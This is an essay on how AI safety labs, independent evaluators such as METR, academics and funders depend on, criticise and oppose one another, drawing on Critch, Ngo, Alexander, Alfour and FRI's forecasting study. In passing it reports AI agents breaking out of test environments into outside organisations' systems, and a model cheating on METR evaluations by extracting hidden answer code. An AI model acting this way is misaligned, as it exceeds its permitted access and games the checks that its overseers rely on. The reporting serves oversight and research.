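# Cooperation and hostility among AI safety researchers, labs and funders

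## Who works on AI safety and how the groups depend on one another

AI safety research is work meant to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, including harm from systems that act against their developers' intentions. Researchers do this work at companies that compete to build the most capable AI models, at independent nonprofits and at universities. A fairly small number of foundations and donors pay for much of the work outside the companies. Each group has something the others cannot easily get elsewhere. The groups also compete for staff, criticise one another in public and in some cases regard one another as a danger to the world. People in the field disagree about how much of this hostility there can be before it damages their shared work.

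### The four kinds of group

In the field, "labs" means the companies that develop the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* stresses that they are businesses with products to sell. Even so, a growing share of safety research happens inside them.

Independent research groups work outside the labs. Some are evaluators, which test a lab's models or inspect its safety practices. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, measures what AI agents can do on their own and studies whether their developers could lose control of them. Apollo Research looks for signs that a model might covertly work against its developer. Evaluators received little attention until the autumn of 2026, according to a CNBC report that Formosa Deportiva reposted as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into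 the spotlight* (2026). Then Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring independent evaluators inside his company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the idea. On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

Academics came to the subject more slowly. The computer scientist Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at UC Berkeley about a decade ago. But David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until recently most academics thought the field "very fringe". Students now want to work in it, and applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, have grown roughly twentyfold in three years.

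The best-known funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy. Transformer, which is itself funded mainly by the foundation, counted more than $205 million in Coefficient Giving grants since January 2024 to groups working on the arrival of transformative AI. A single grant in October 2026 gave $22.7 million to the research nonprofit Epoch AI, according to *Funders*, Epoch AI's list of its donors. Other funders include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Longview Philanthropy and Britain's AI Security Institute, a public body.

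### What each needs from the others

Access to the models is the scarcest resource. Anyone can test a model that is on sale, or download one whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Only the lab can supply a version still in training, or the model's unedited reasoning. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen reports on model evaluations between March 2023 and September 2026. METR worked in partnership with the developer on twelve of them. The other three, written without any company's involvement, all concern DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models with public weights. Outside researchers may well come to depend on the labs even more. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo, argues in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that release to the public is "no longer the important barrier for harm". If he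 is right, the most important period is before release, when only the lab has the model.

Computing power is nearly as hard to get. Less than a decade ago, a university could train a language model on a few graphics processors. A frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 of them and hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Transformer. Nonprofits cannot pay for that either. METR takes no money from AI companies but uses "significant free tokens" from them. Tokens are the units of text by which labs measure the use of their models.

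Independent work is funded mostly by donors, because federal agencies in the United States have shown little interest in funding it. Many of these donors have ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do the most good per dollar and counts AI among its chief concerns. Some of the expenses are unusual. One tester told Axios that to check models responsibly against serious, unpublished software flaws, his team would have to buy such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the governments of Russia and North Korea. Donors have no models and seldom have laboratories, so they depend on capable researchers to take their money and, for many questions, on an AI lab to give those researchers access to its models.

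Staff move between all of these groups. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from labs, so labs in effect train staff for the independent groups. Labs also offer higher pay than those groups do. A doctoral student in computer science earns about a fifth as much as the median member of OpenAI's technical staff.

Outside researchers also depend on the labs for information about incidents. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test, and Anthropic later disclosed that Claude models had got out of sealed test environments and into the systems of outside organisations. The victim of a break-in can see the damage, but the lab holds the record of what the agents did and reasoned beforehand. METR and Redwood Research, another independent group, documented the OpenAI case, and METR later investigated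 Anthropic's. But both companies kept considerable control over what the outsiders could see, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out.

Labs lack credibility because a company that vouches for its own product persuades few people. A respected outsider who has looked inside the company can persuade more. Independent groups also have a credibility problem, since many of their researchers skip peer review and publish on preprint servers or on LessWrong, an online forum. Hobbhahn defends this by saying that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compares to three years in any other field. Universities could give AI safety some of the public trust that scientists enjoy, but relations with academics are not always good. Researchers in natural language processing have complained that newcomers from AI safety ignore academic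 venues and then "rediscover" existing methods.

### From a grant to a published finding

In October 2024 the Audacious Project, a funding collaborative housed at TED, raised about $38 million for Canary, a joint effort by METR and the research institute RAND to build tests for dangerous capabilities. About $17 million of this was for METR, according to its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). METR was to use the money to develop methods of testing whether AI systems can act as autonomous agents, and to help companies and governments run the tests.

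Twenty months later METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a new OpenAI model. OpenAI supplied both the final version and a "railfree" version (apparently one without the usual safeguards), along with the model's raw chain of thought, a technical guide and answers to a risk questionnaire. It also told METR about incidents inside the company. METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time.

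Sol's time horizon was hard to measure because Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Counting cheating as failure, METR (2026) estimated a horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting it as success raised the estimate above 270 hours. Excluding the cheated runs gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, which is too wide to be very informative. METR considered none of these estimates robust, but it still concluded that Sol would not fully automate AI research and fell short of the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's own safety framework. It based that conclusion on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

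The finding therefore depended on donors' money, METR's methods and staff, and OpenAI's model and data. METR has many donors, and nobody could trace the Audacious grant to this one test. In return, OpenAI got a favourable comment from METR, which wrote that the company's success in catching and reporting Sol's misbehaviour was a reassuring sign that it would catch worse misbehaviour. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve the text before it appeared. METR reports that this review changed none of its conclusions. It adds that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that rested on non-public information, and that readers should not mistake the exercise for formal oversight.

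### Shared origins

Many of these people knew or read one another before there was much of an industry. Scott Alexander told the story in a GPT-3-era essay on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, was an early proponent of AI safety who had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligence. Alexander guesses that DeepMind hoped to gather the talent in one place, under careful leaders, so that nobody would have to race. OpenAI followed as a nonprofit and warned in its founding statement of the damage that human-level AI could do. Alexander thinks its creation probably started the race with DeepMind. Some of OpenAI's safety researchers later left to found Anthropic, which they presented as the more safety-conscious company. By Alexander's account, most of the $580 million in an early funding round came from effective altruists and from rationalists, the community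 around LessWrong. METR comes from the same circles. It began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI.

Transformer credits friendships and working ties from a shared past with much of the field's close collaboration and information-sharing. These ties also make disagreements personal. Someone who leaves a company because it is not careful enough, and then competes with it, is passing judgment on former colleagues. People who recommended jobs at the labs, or gave money to them, have had to ask whether they helped start a race they feared. In a comment on LessWrong, Gabriel Alfour describes a community that repeatedly supported DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic while resenting them. He thinks open enmity would have made the relationship clearer.

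*Big Picture AI Safety*, an interview study that the research nonprofit FAR.AI published in 2024, records some of this resentment. The interviewer spoke to 17 specialists between March 2023 and February 2024. Five thought that the existence of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind was probably a bad thing, and three complained that the safety community was too cozy with these companies. One interviewee, Daniel Filan, said that if people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, one might suspect that something had gone wrong. Another, Jamie Bernardi, thought OpenAI might have done more good than harm, because ChatGPT got policymakers to pay attention. Eight said that the field was too insular. Two of those eight were referring to its dismissive treatment of AI ethics researchers, who work on problems such as racism and the concentration of power, and two were referring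 to its limited contact with universities.

These counts are minimums, since not every topic came up in every interview. The sample was not representative and included nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest groups in the field and a frequent target of the others' criticism. The study is best read as a record of how some insiders felt in the first year or so after ChatGPT's release.

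### Competition, conflict, criticism and enmity

People in these arguments often fail to distinguish competition, conflict, criticism and enmity. Competition means seeking the same customers, staff, money or credit, and it can happen under agreed rules. Conflict is a clash of aims that the parties may still try to settle to mutual benefit. Criticism means arguing that another group's work or conduct is wrong. Enmity means that each side expects to gain from the other's defeat and no longer looks for mutual benefit.

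The LessWrong post *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety* distinguishes conflict from enmity using two people and their utility functions (numerical scores for how much each of them likes an outcome). If Alice becomes convinced that Bob's utility function is the negative of her own, she will expect anything that raises her score to lower his by the same amount. She then has no reason to look for changes that would make both of them better off, even if she is wrong about Bob. Readers of the post added that enmity can be one-sided, in which case the side that fails to notice it may come off worse, and that even bitter enemies may keep some rules, such as a ban on chemical weapons.

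METR and Anthropic have had the first three kinds of friction without the fourth. They compete for staff. METR's head, Elizabeth Barnes, writes that METR must hire people who might otherwise work at frontier labs, while the pay labs offer keeps rising. METR has also criticised Anthropic's work. In May 2026 it published a review of the company's argument that its models posed little risk of catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had given METR a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. In *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR observed that the company's case relied substantially on evidence the public could not see. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise its report, and said it would publish a further review if other changes affected its opinions.

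METR and Anthropic are in conflict over what the public may read. In November, METR reported from internal data and interviews that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before. This was awkward for Anthropic because its chief executive was calling for a slowdown. Anthropic redacted much of the report. Sam McCandlish, one of its co-founders, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

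None of this ended Anthropic's relationship with METR. In October, between the critical review and the awkward report, Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and access close to an employee's, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Self-interest could explain this, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had good reason to want an outside opinion. Because each side expected to gain from the other's continued work, they could be in conflict without being enemies.

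### Where the disagreement lies

Two organisations can be on good terms and still face the pressures that affect the whole field. These pressures can create a collective action problem, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off than if they had acted together. For example, if each lab gains by cutting a month of safety testing whatever its rivals do, they all cut it, and they all release less-tested models without any of them getting ahead.

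People who accept that description disagree about what follows from it. Some think labs, researchers and funders should treat one another as partners, because none of them can make AI safe alone. Others think certain groups, especially the labs, are doing something so dangerous that safety researchers should treat them as opponents. Still others would cooperate only on particular tasks, under explicit terms, and otherwise stay independent.

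The choice between these positions depends largely on four questions of fact. Does competition between labs lower safety, as some formal models of an AI race predict? Do rivals share the information that matters, or only what they lose little by sharing? Can outsiders still report what they find when they depend on labs for access and on funders with financial and personal ties to those labs? How have the field's open disputes affected the research and the people who do it?

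## The case for treating other groups as partners

People who want labs, researchers and funders to treat one another as partners argue first that each group needs a lot from the others. The strongest form of this view also holds that hostility is itself a cause of AI risk. Many measures that would make AI safer, such as passing on a warning about a dangerous model or slowing down together, require two parties to look for an arrangement that suits both, and enemies stop looking for one. They may also strike first out of fear, causing the harm that each expected from the other.

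### How talk of enemies could raise the risk

Andrew Critch made this argument in March 2026 in *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety*, the LessWrong post that distinguishes conflict from enmity. Critch is a mathematician involved in several of the groups. He runs the company Encultured AI, works about one day a week at the Center for Human-Compatible AI and volunteers for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He had already asked for more empathy and less vilification of OpenAI in *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety*.

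The 2026 post describes a chain of events in which someone promotes enmity between two groups, the groups come into conflict, and the conflict ends in catastrophe. The first step relies on what Critch calls hyperstition, an idea that helps bring about what it describes. If a speaker tells two groups on tense terms that their leaders hate each other, and the leaders believe it, each has more reason to act like an enemy. On the later steps, Critch thinks that groups convinced they must destroy each other to get what they want are more likely to try than groups that expect to find a bargain. He has AI systems in mind as well as people.

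Critch gives no formal model, but a standard game called the stag hunt shows how the first link could work. Two groups each decide whether to cooperate or obstruct. If both cooperate, each scores 3. A group that cooperates while the other obstructs scores 0, and a group that obstructs scores 2 whatever the other does. If a group thinks the other will cooperate with probability p, cooperating scores 3p on average, which beats 2 only when p is above two-thirds. If both groups start with p at 0.7, they will cooperate. If a speech then lowers p to 0.6 for both, they will obstruct, and the speaker will seem to have been right all along, although neither group's aims have changed.

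Critch ranks statements of this kind by intensity, using an imaginary speaker called Alice. If somebody asks her privately whether the leaders of two groups hate each other, and she says that she isn't sure or would rather leave the question to them, she promotes nothing. It is minimal promotion if she tells one colleague with no ties to the groups that they basically hate each other, weak if she tells a few colleagues who do have ties, and moderate if she says in a meeting of both groups that they obviously want to destroy each other. The strongest case is a prominent social media post telling one leader that the other hates him and wants to destroy him. The ranking does not depend on whether the statements are true. Even if Alice is certain and never lies, she still chooses how often to raise the subject, how emphatically, and in front of whom.

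Critch estimates that perhaps hundreds of people do this about AI, and activists are especially prone to it because stories about enemies hold people's attention. Much of his evidence comes from private conversations that he thinks it would be impolite to publish, so readers have to take his word for the number. His public example is a post in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, told the American Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, that the heads of AI companies would discard him like used toilet paper if they could. Critch doubts that they would. He also found it odd that nobody in the most prominent replies asked whether it helps to set military leaders against AI developers.

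Critch claims less than the post's title might suggest. He believes that such talk increases the risk of extinction, but he argues only that there is a way for it to cause harm, and he concedes that open discussion may do enough good to outweigh that harm. He suggests a mild remedy, which is to tell the speaker that a remark seems to escalate a conflict when there are better ways to resolve it. Some may call this tone-policing, but Critch answers that real policing involves a threat of force, and he is threatening nobody.

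### When the enmity already exists

The main objection to Critch's argument builds on his readers' point that enmity can be one-sided. If group B has not noticed group A's hostility, a warning may help B more than anything else. The stag hunt supports this, because a group that cooperates with a determined obstructer scores 0 but would have scored 2 with a timely warning. People who seem to be promoting enmity would often say they are giving this kind of warning.

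In what appears to be his reply, Critch agrees that warning people about their enemies can help them, but says Yudkowsky was doing something else, because in another post he had called Hegseth's position even worse than Amodei's. Criticising both men while offering to warn one of them, Critch says, would tend to turn each camp against the other. The reader who had raised the objection then reread Yudkowsky's words and reached a different interpretation, in which he was alerting political leaders in general to a conflict with AI companies that the companies had already recognised. Critch had chosen this example for its clarity, but two careful readers still could not agree whether it was a warning or a provocation. Such disagreement is a serious practical difficulty for anybody who wants to discourage provocations but allow warnings.

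Another commenter defended deliberately making enmity mutual. Suppose A has been hostile and has faced no consequences. B can gain some leverage and make life without an agreement worse for A, who must then either negotiate or fight openly. The commenter admits that everybody loses if A fights. But A might negotiate instead, and Critch's post doesn't directly address that possibility. His best answer is probably his own definition of enmity. B's threat works only if A believes that B would stop once they had a deal, and a party that still wants a deal is in conflict with A, which Critch accepts can be constructive. If B has come to want A's defeat for its own sake, A has no reason to negotiate.

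Anger also motivates people. One reader imagined a group A that is about to harm B while sincerely believing it is doing good. B might defend itself more energetically if it hated A than if it merely disagreed, and pointing to A's negligence would be enough to produce that hatred without lying. The reader who had first objected to Critch agreed with him here and listed the disadvantages. Hostility would make it harder to show A its mistake. B would waste effort on hostile acts that did it no good, and A might retaliate and win. The fight would also use up resources on both sides, including some that A could have used to understand why its plans were dangerous. Which effect is larger surely depends on whether A is open to persuasion at all, which is a factual question about particular labs.

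The strongest objection is about honesty. To avoid promoting enmity, people have to weigh the effects of a true statement before they make it, and some will end up saying less than they know. The commenter who raised this gave the example of the relationship between Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman, which the commenter thinks goes beyond ordinary competition. Policymakers attend international summits assuming that the two can work together about as well as other business leaders, and researchers write governance plans that depend on it. If the assumption is false, tactful silence leaves both groups mistaken.

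Critch's advice about how often, how loudly and where to speak fits gossip better than this case, because a policymaker who needs to know whether two companies will cooperate needs a plain answer. But a plain answer can claim too much. Altman later endorsed Amodei's plan for independent evaluators, so anyone who had inferred from the two men's dislike of each other that they could agree on nothing would have been wrong. Observers can report that two leaders are on bad terms, give the evidence, and leave open what the leaders will do about a specific proposal.

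Some of Critch's defenders also distinguished between condemning what people do and condemning what they are. A researcher who hears that building superintelligence is reckless can still reconsider, but if he is called a murderer, he may decide that he has nothing left to lose, and friends who might have changed his mind may conclude that nobody can. This version of the position allows plenty of harsh criticism, but it assumes that reaching individual researchers matters. A commenter replied that it hardly does, because others will always be ready to replace anyone who quits.

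### How efforts to control AI create opponents

Critch discusses what people say about groups that are already at odds, while Richard Ngo's *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024) discusses how the safety community's way of working creates opponents. Ngo worked at OpenAI when he wrote the essay but published it in a personal capacity.

Ngo begins by claiming that the community is "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to take actions that greatly increase its power. It raises large sums of money, seeks influence in governments and companies, and tries to shape the values of AI systems. It also favors people who worry about AI risk for jobs and grants, recruits students, and tries to keep some research and model weights from being released. He says that none of this makes its members selfish, or even mistaken, and that nobody gets anything done without some power.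 He thinks the community goes further than most advocacy groups because it judges actions by their consequences, feels that time is short, and focuses on elites.

Ngo then argues that people resist anyone who appears to be gathering power. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a stated motive is sincere or merely convenient, so they judge actions by their effect on who controls what. Ngo considers this sensible because so many arguments are excuses. He sees this resistance in public criticism of labs that withheld their models and of billionaires' philanthropy, in press coverage that treats AI safety as a conspiracy, in AI ethicists' question about whose values the systems will follow, and in the movement for unrestricted open-source AI. The AI safety community may be able to bear each reaction on its own, but the damage to its reputation accumulates and encourages an "us vs them" mentality.

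Ngo then argues that the stakes will rise. Most people did not see control over AI as an important kind of power, so few competed for it, and people worried about safety were able to help found three leading labs. As AI becomes more valuable, more people who are extremely good at winning power struggles will compete for control of it. Those who took AI seriously early may gain great influence or lose badly, and plans that require them to win will become harder to carry out.

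Ngo recommends paying more attention to legitimacy, for example through work that informs the public or prevents anybody from concentrating too much power. He would also have the community care less about whether decision-makers already worry about AI and more about whether they are competent, since competent people will take the risks seriously once they can see them. His last piece of advice, which he thinks may matter most in practice, is to make contributions that improve the odds of a good outcome if the rest of the world cooperates, rather than trying to ensure one. People who believe it is their job to ensure a good outcome will want to control everyone who might spoil the plan. Their efforts provoke resistance, which alarms them and leads them to seek more control.

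The essay supports its second step with a list of hostile reactions, but we can't tell from a list whether the hostility would have arisen anyway. Mike Levine made a similar point on the Effective Altruism Forum against those who say that AI safety advocates started the conflict with the industry. He argues that blaming the advocates requires assuming that an unregulated industry is the natural state of things and that any attempt at oversight is an attack. Companies that stood to lose from regulation had a reason to oppose it, however modest the proposal. Ngo's loop seems more convincing for people with less at stake, such as academics and open-source developers, who might have remained allies under a less controlling approach.

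A later reviewer on LessWrong accepted the factual statements in Ngo's essay but gave it a score of 0. The reviewer thought Ngo and many of his readers had badly underestimated how hard it is to keep AI safety from becoming a partisan issue in the United States. In the reviewer's view, Americans have sorted themselves socially into two political camps, and any issue that becomes prominent will tend to divide them unless the voting system changes, for example to proportional representation. Advocates need prominence to get laws passed, so they must accept some polarisation. If this is right, a gentler manner will do little to protect a bill in Congress. But the reviewer's mechanism depends on parties and elections, so it is no reason to think that an evaluator and a lab, or a funder and a university department, must become hostile as well.

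### Do opponents converge when they work together?

In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, a thread of comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ngo writes that there is "much more disagreement on vibes and culture", suggesting that part of the quarrel isn't about substance. He adds that he too would like AI development to go more slowly. If disputes about AI risk were generally like this, people who argued patiently and in good faith ought to end up closer together.

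The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has studied disagreement about AI risk through adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work on a question together, describe each other's views fairly, and agree in advance which evidence would change their minds. In FRI's large 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts and skilled general forecasters had disagreed about extinction risk and hardly changed each other's minds. Critics said that the participants had not engaged for long enough, or with good enough advocates. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the follow-up adversarial collaboration, which tried to address those criticisms.

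The project brought together 22 people for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Eleven were sceptics: nine "superforecasters", who have excellent records on short-range questions, and two subject experts. The other eleven were concerned about AI, and most were safety researchers or researchers who knew the field well. FRI paid participants by the hour. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Every two weeks, each person had a video call with someone from the other side, usually with a moderator. They summarised each other's views and looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers ought to change their estimates and would usually be known by 2030. Moderators stepped in on the project's online forum when a discussion turned combative.

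The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined this as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy below $1 trillion a year.

| | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

Almost all of the small convergence came from the concerned group, and much of it had little to do with the sceptics' arguments. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

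Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap that remained. In a survey at the end, each side could state the other's best arguments roughly as the other side would have. Relations were decent too. Seven of the eleven sceptics were satisfied with the concerned group and one was dissatisfied, while six of the concerned group were satisfied with the sceptics and three were dissatisfied. Some people on both sides still felt misunderstood, and Rosenberg and colleagues allow that there may be a deeper kind of understanding that takes longer to reach.

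The participants also couldn't find a near-term event that would settle the matter. They and the researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The best one for narrowing the gap was whether METR or a similar group would find, by 2030, that an AI system could do such things as copy itself and avoid shutdown. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer would be expected to shrink the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The change is small partly because a consistent forecaster's current estimate must equal the probability-weighted average of the estimates he might hold later. Someone at 0.1% can therefore expect at most a one-in-ten chance of ever rising above 1%.

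A theorem by the game theorist Robert Aumann helps show why the FRI groups still disagreed. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains that rational people cannot go on disagreeing if they begin with identical prior beliefs and all know one another's current estimates and rationality. The FRI groups began with different beliefs. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theory. The concerned group thought first of what has often happened to other species once a more intelligent one arrived. Courtesy and good summaries do little to change such starting beliefs.

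This suggests that goodwill may not produce agreement, but groups may be able to work as partners without agreeing. When asked about the next thousand years and a broader set of disasters, including a halving of the population or a collapse in well-being, the concerned group gave a median forecast of 40% and the sceptics 30%. Several sceptics found their own low forecasts for this century alarming. One wrote that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance, since either was far too high. People who believe that can support the same safety measures even when their forecasts differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

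The study was also a weak test of hostility. It had no comparison group that argued in the usual hostile way, and FRI had chosen participants partly for being collaborative. Open Philanthropy paid for the project and recommended many of the concerned participants. None of the participants were selling a product or competing with a rival. The forecasts date from spring 2023, and the sceptics had said that real demonstrations of dangerous capabilities would change their views more than theory would. OpenAI's agents have since broken into Hugging Face, so the same people might give different forecasts now.

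Later work has looked at the method itself. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) covered the subject in the journal *Risk Analysis*. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 such projects, mostly in the behavioural sciences. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, was also an author of the FRI report. About 34% of the scholars said that beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and 41% said it was complicated. Most reported little or no personal conflict, and 27 of the 29 would do it again, nine of them only under the right circumstances, but none said the results had favoured their opponent. Isch and colleagues had written to 87 people, and nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied, so their data probably understate how much conflict the method involves.

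The participants advised choosing opponents who are willing to learn, writing down the methods and predictions beforehand, and appointing a neutral arbiter whom both sides trust. One arbiter analysed the data without knowing which experimental condition was which, so that she could not favour anyone. A lab and a critic could do all of this even if they disliked each other.

Groups that work together would still have to find a test worth running. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, a study from an adversarial collaboration between theories of consciousness, warns that looking for experiments on which every theory makes a prediction can push researchers towards side issues. The FRI participants had a similar problem. The questions that mattered most to the concerned group tended to be about alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend.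 The sceptics cared more about lethal technologies and signs of AI systems seeking power, so evidence that resolved one group's doubts would often not have changed the other group's views.

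## The case for treating some groups as opponents

Eight weeks of courteous argument in FRI's project barely changed anyone's forecast. People who want to treat the labs as opponents can argue that much longer discussions with the labs have also changed little. Worried researchers were talking to the labs' founders before some of the labs existed, and the labs are still racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at almost everything. People who hold this view oppose the labs, and sometimes those who help the labs, but few want to fight evaluators or universities.

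### The argument against the labs

Supporters of treating some groups as opponents argue that superintelligence might kill everyone, including billions of people who never agreed to take the risk, and that good relations with the companies building it matter little by comparison. The companies' leaders know about the danger. Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", as quoted in Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*. In 2023 he, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, signed a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

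Alfour, who wishes the LessWrong community had been more hostile to the labs, argues that its friendliness also helped them. He cites Yudkowsky introducing Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel, people from the community founding Anthropic, and Paul Christiano's work at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Christiano meant this work as safety research, but it helped make ChatGPT possible.

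Persuasion has not stopped the race. The physicist Max Tegmark says in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, an October 2025 post on LessWrong, that he invited the chief executive of every leading American AI company to sign a new statement, but none of them did. The statement called for a prohibition on superintelligence until developers could build it safely and the public wanted it.

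Some of these premises are firmer than others. FRI's sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe at about 0.1%, but even that chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths. The labs' knowledge of the danger is well documented, but it doesn't prove bad faith. A chief executive can believe that AI might cause extinction, that somebody will build it anyway, and that his own company will be more careful than others. Persuasion has also had some effect, since by autumn 2026 Amodei was calling for a slowdown himself. His critics can answer that Anthropic was then developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to METR.

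### Alexander's fossil fuel community

Few safety researchers acted on this argument, which is odd if it is so simple. Scott Alexander discussed this in 2022, in the same essay that traced the origins of the labs. He asked readers to imagine a "fossil fuel community" that included both oil companies and environmentalists. Exxon and Shell would work on "fossil fuel capabilities" and Greenpeace on "fossil fuel safety". They would all go to the same parties, and Greta Thunberg might one day tire of protest and go into coal.

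Alexander thought AI safety really was like this. Two of the biggest safety teams worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, the two companies doing most to advance AI. Many researchers believed the best hope was to delay superintelligence until people knew how to control it, yet they were pleased for friends who took jobs speeding it up. They could have behaved more like environmentalists, showing some disapproval of those friends and campaigning for regulation. Even clumsy rules might have helped, because in his view Europe's ban on genetically modified organisms and America's restrictions on nuclear power had effectively stopped both industries.

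He wanted to keep the alliance mainly because of the race to build advanced AI. He argued that a shaming campaign would do the most damage to the companies sensitive to criticism, which at the time meant DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the lead would then pass to firms such as Facebook that cared less about safety, or eventually to China. He asked whether readers would prefer superintelligence from OpenAI in 2040, from Facebook in 2044 or from China in 2048. He admitted that he had invented the dates, and that a delay of thirty years might allow a revolution in safety techniques.

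Whether shaming a careful company reduces risk depends on how much safer it is than its competitors and how much any resulting delay helps. Suppose a careful company would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a careless one building the same system in the same year would have a 30% chance. If shaming the careful company puts the careless one in the lead but delays the system, the delay must cut the careless company's risk by a third to break even. Nobody knows whether four years of extra research would do that. If the companies differ less than they claim, a much shorter delay would be enough.

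Alexander also listed what the safety community would lose by betraying the AI companies, and called the case for doing so "pretty slim". The companies paid for real safety research and gave the researchers their latest models. Most AI researchers elsewhere were neutral or friendly towards safety, and attacking their profession might make them feel about the safety community the way Texas oilmen feel about environmentalists. Companies on good terms with the community might agree to temporary measures, such as a common policy on publishing dangerous results, or help to draft regulation.

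Alexander's argument about the race works better against shaming than against lawmaking, because a law would bind Facebook as much as OpenAI. He recognized this and suggested alliances with trade unions, privacy advocates and others who wanted AI regulated. But an American law would still leave China free to continue. When he told policy researchers how hard a treaty with China would be, they asked whether it was harder than the technical problem of aligning AI, and he conceded the point.

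Since then, part of the community has openly turned against the labs. According to Goldman (2026) in Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI*, a Dutch activist founded PauseAI in 2023 to campaign for a halt to the most advanced AI, and two of its former members started the more confrontational Stop AI a year later. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had long treated persuading the public as a distraction, but they have now written a book for the public and met Senator Bernie Sanders. In March 2026 Soares spoke at a protest outside Anthropic's office. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* puts the crowd at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people.

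Venture capitalists and AI executives have also organised, backing Leading the Future, a network of political committees that has reported raising more than $75 million. Alexander had hoped the companies would instead help write their own restraints. But the loss of access he feared hasn't happened either, since Anthropic let six METR researchers work inside the company that autumn. This is only weak evidence against his fear, because METR isn't a protest group and the field as a whole never became openly hostile to the companies.

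### Fighting an enemy under rules

Alexander listed the harms of hostility, but Alfour thinks that nice people overlook the harm done by refusing to be hostile. In *How to think about enemies*, he uses Greenpeace as his example because he guesses that most of his readers favour nuclear power and market solutions to climate change. In 2019 Greenpeace USA and more than 600 other organisations wrote to Congress that they would "vigorously oppose" laws promoting carbon trading, carbon capture or nuclear power. He concludes that Greenpeace knows it is his readers' enemy, although they don't realise it.

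By "enemy" he means a group whose interests conflict with one's own in a lasting way, where neither side expects a settlement soon and so each will predictably work against the other. He does not mean that Greenpeace is evil or stupid. He describes two mistakes people make. Kind people notice that Greenpeace's supporters are also kind and assume there must be a misunderstanding, so they lose. Tribal people make opposing Greenpeace the centre of their lives and end up denying climate change because Greenpeace says it is real.

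Alfour compares enmity to chess, in which a good move for one player is bad for the other but the players don't use violence. The law, social convention and one's own morals all limit what enemies may do, and he rules out insults and damage to property in Greenpeace's case. He also expects enemies to negotiate, and to do so more politely once both have some power. Much of what he recommends is therefore closer to conflict than to enmity. One commenter made a similar point and suggested "opponent" or "adversary" instead. Alfour kept the word "enemy" because a chess game ends and Greenpeace's opposition to nuclear power probably won't. He expects AI companies to remain enemies until they build superintelligence or something durably prevents them from building it.

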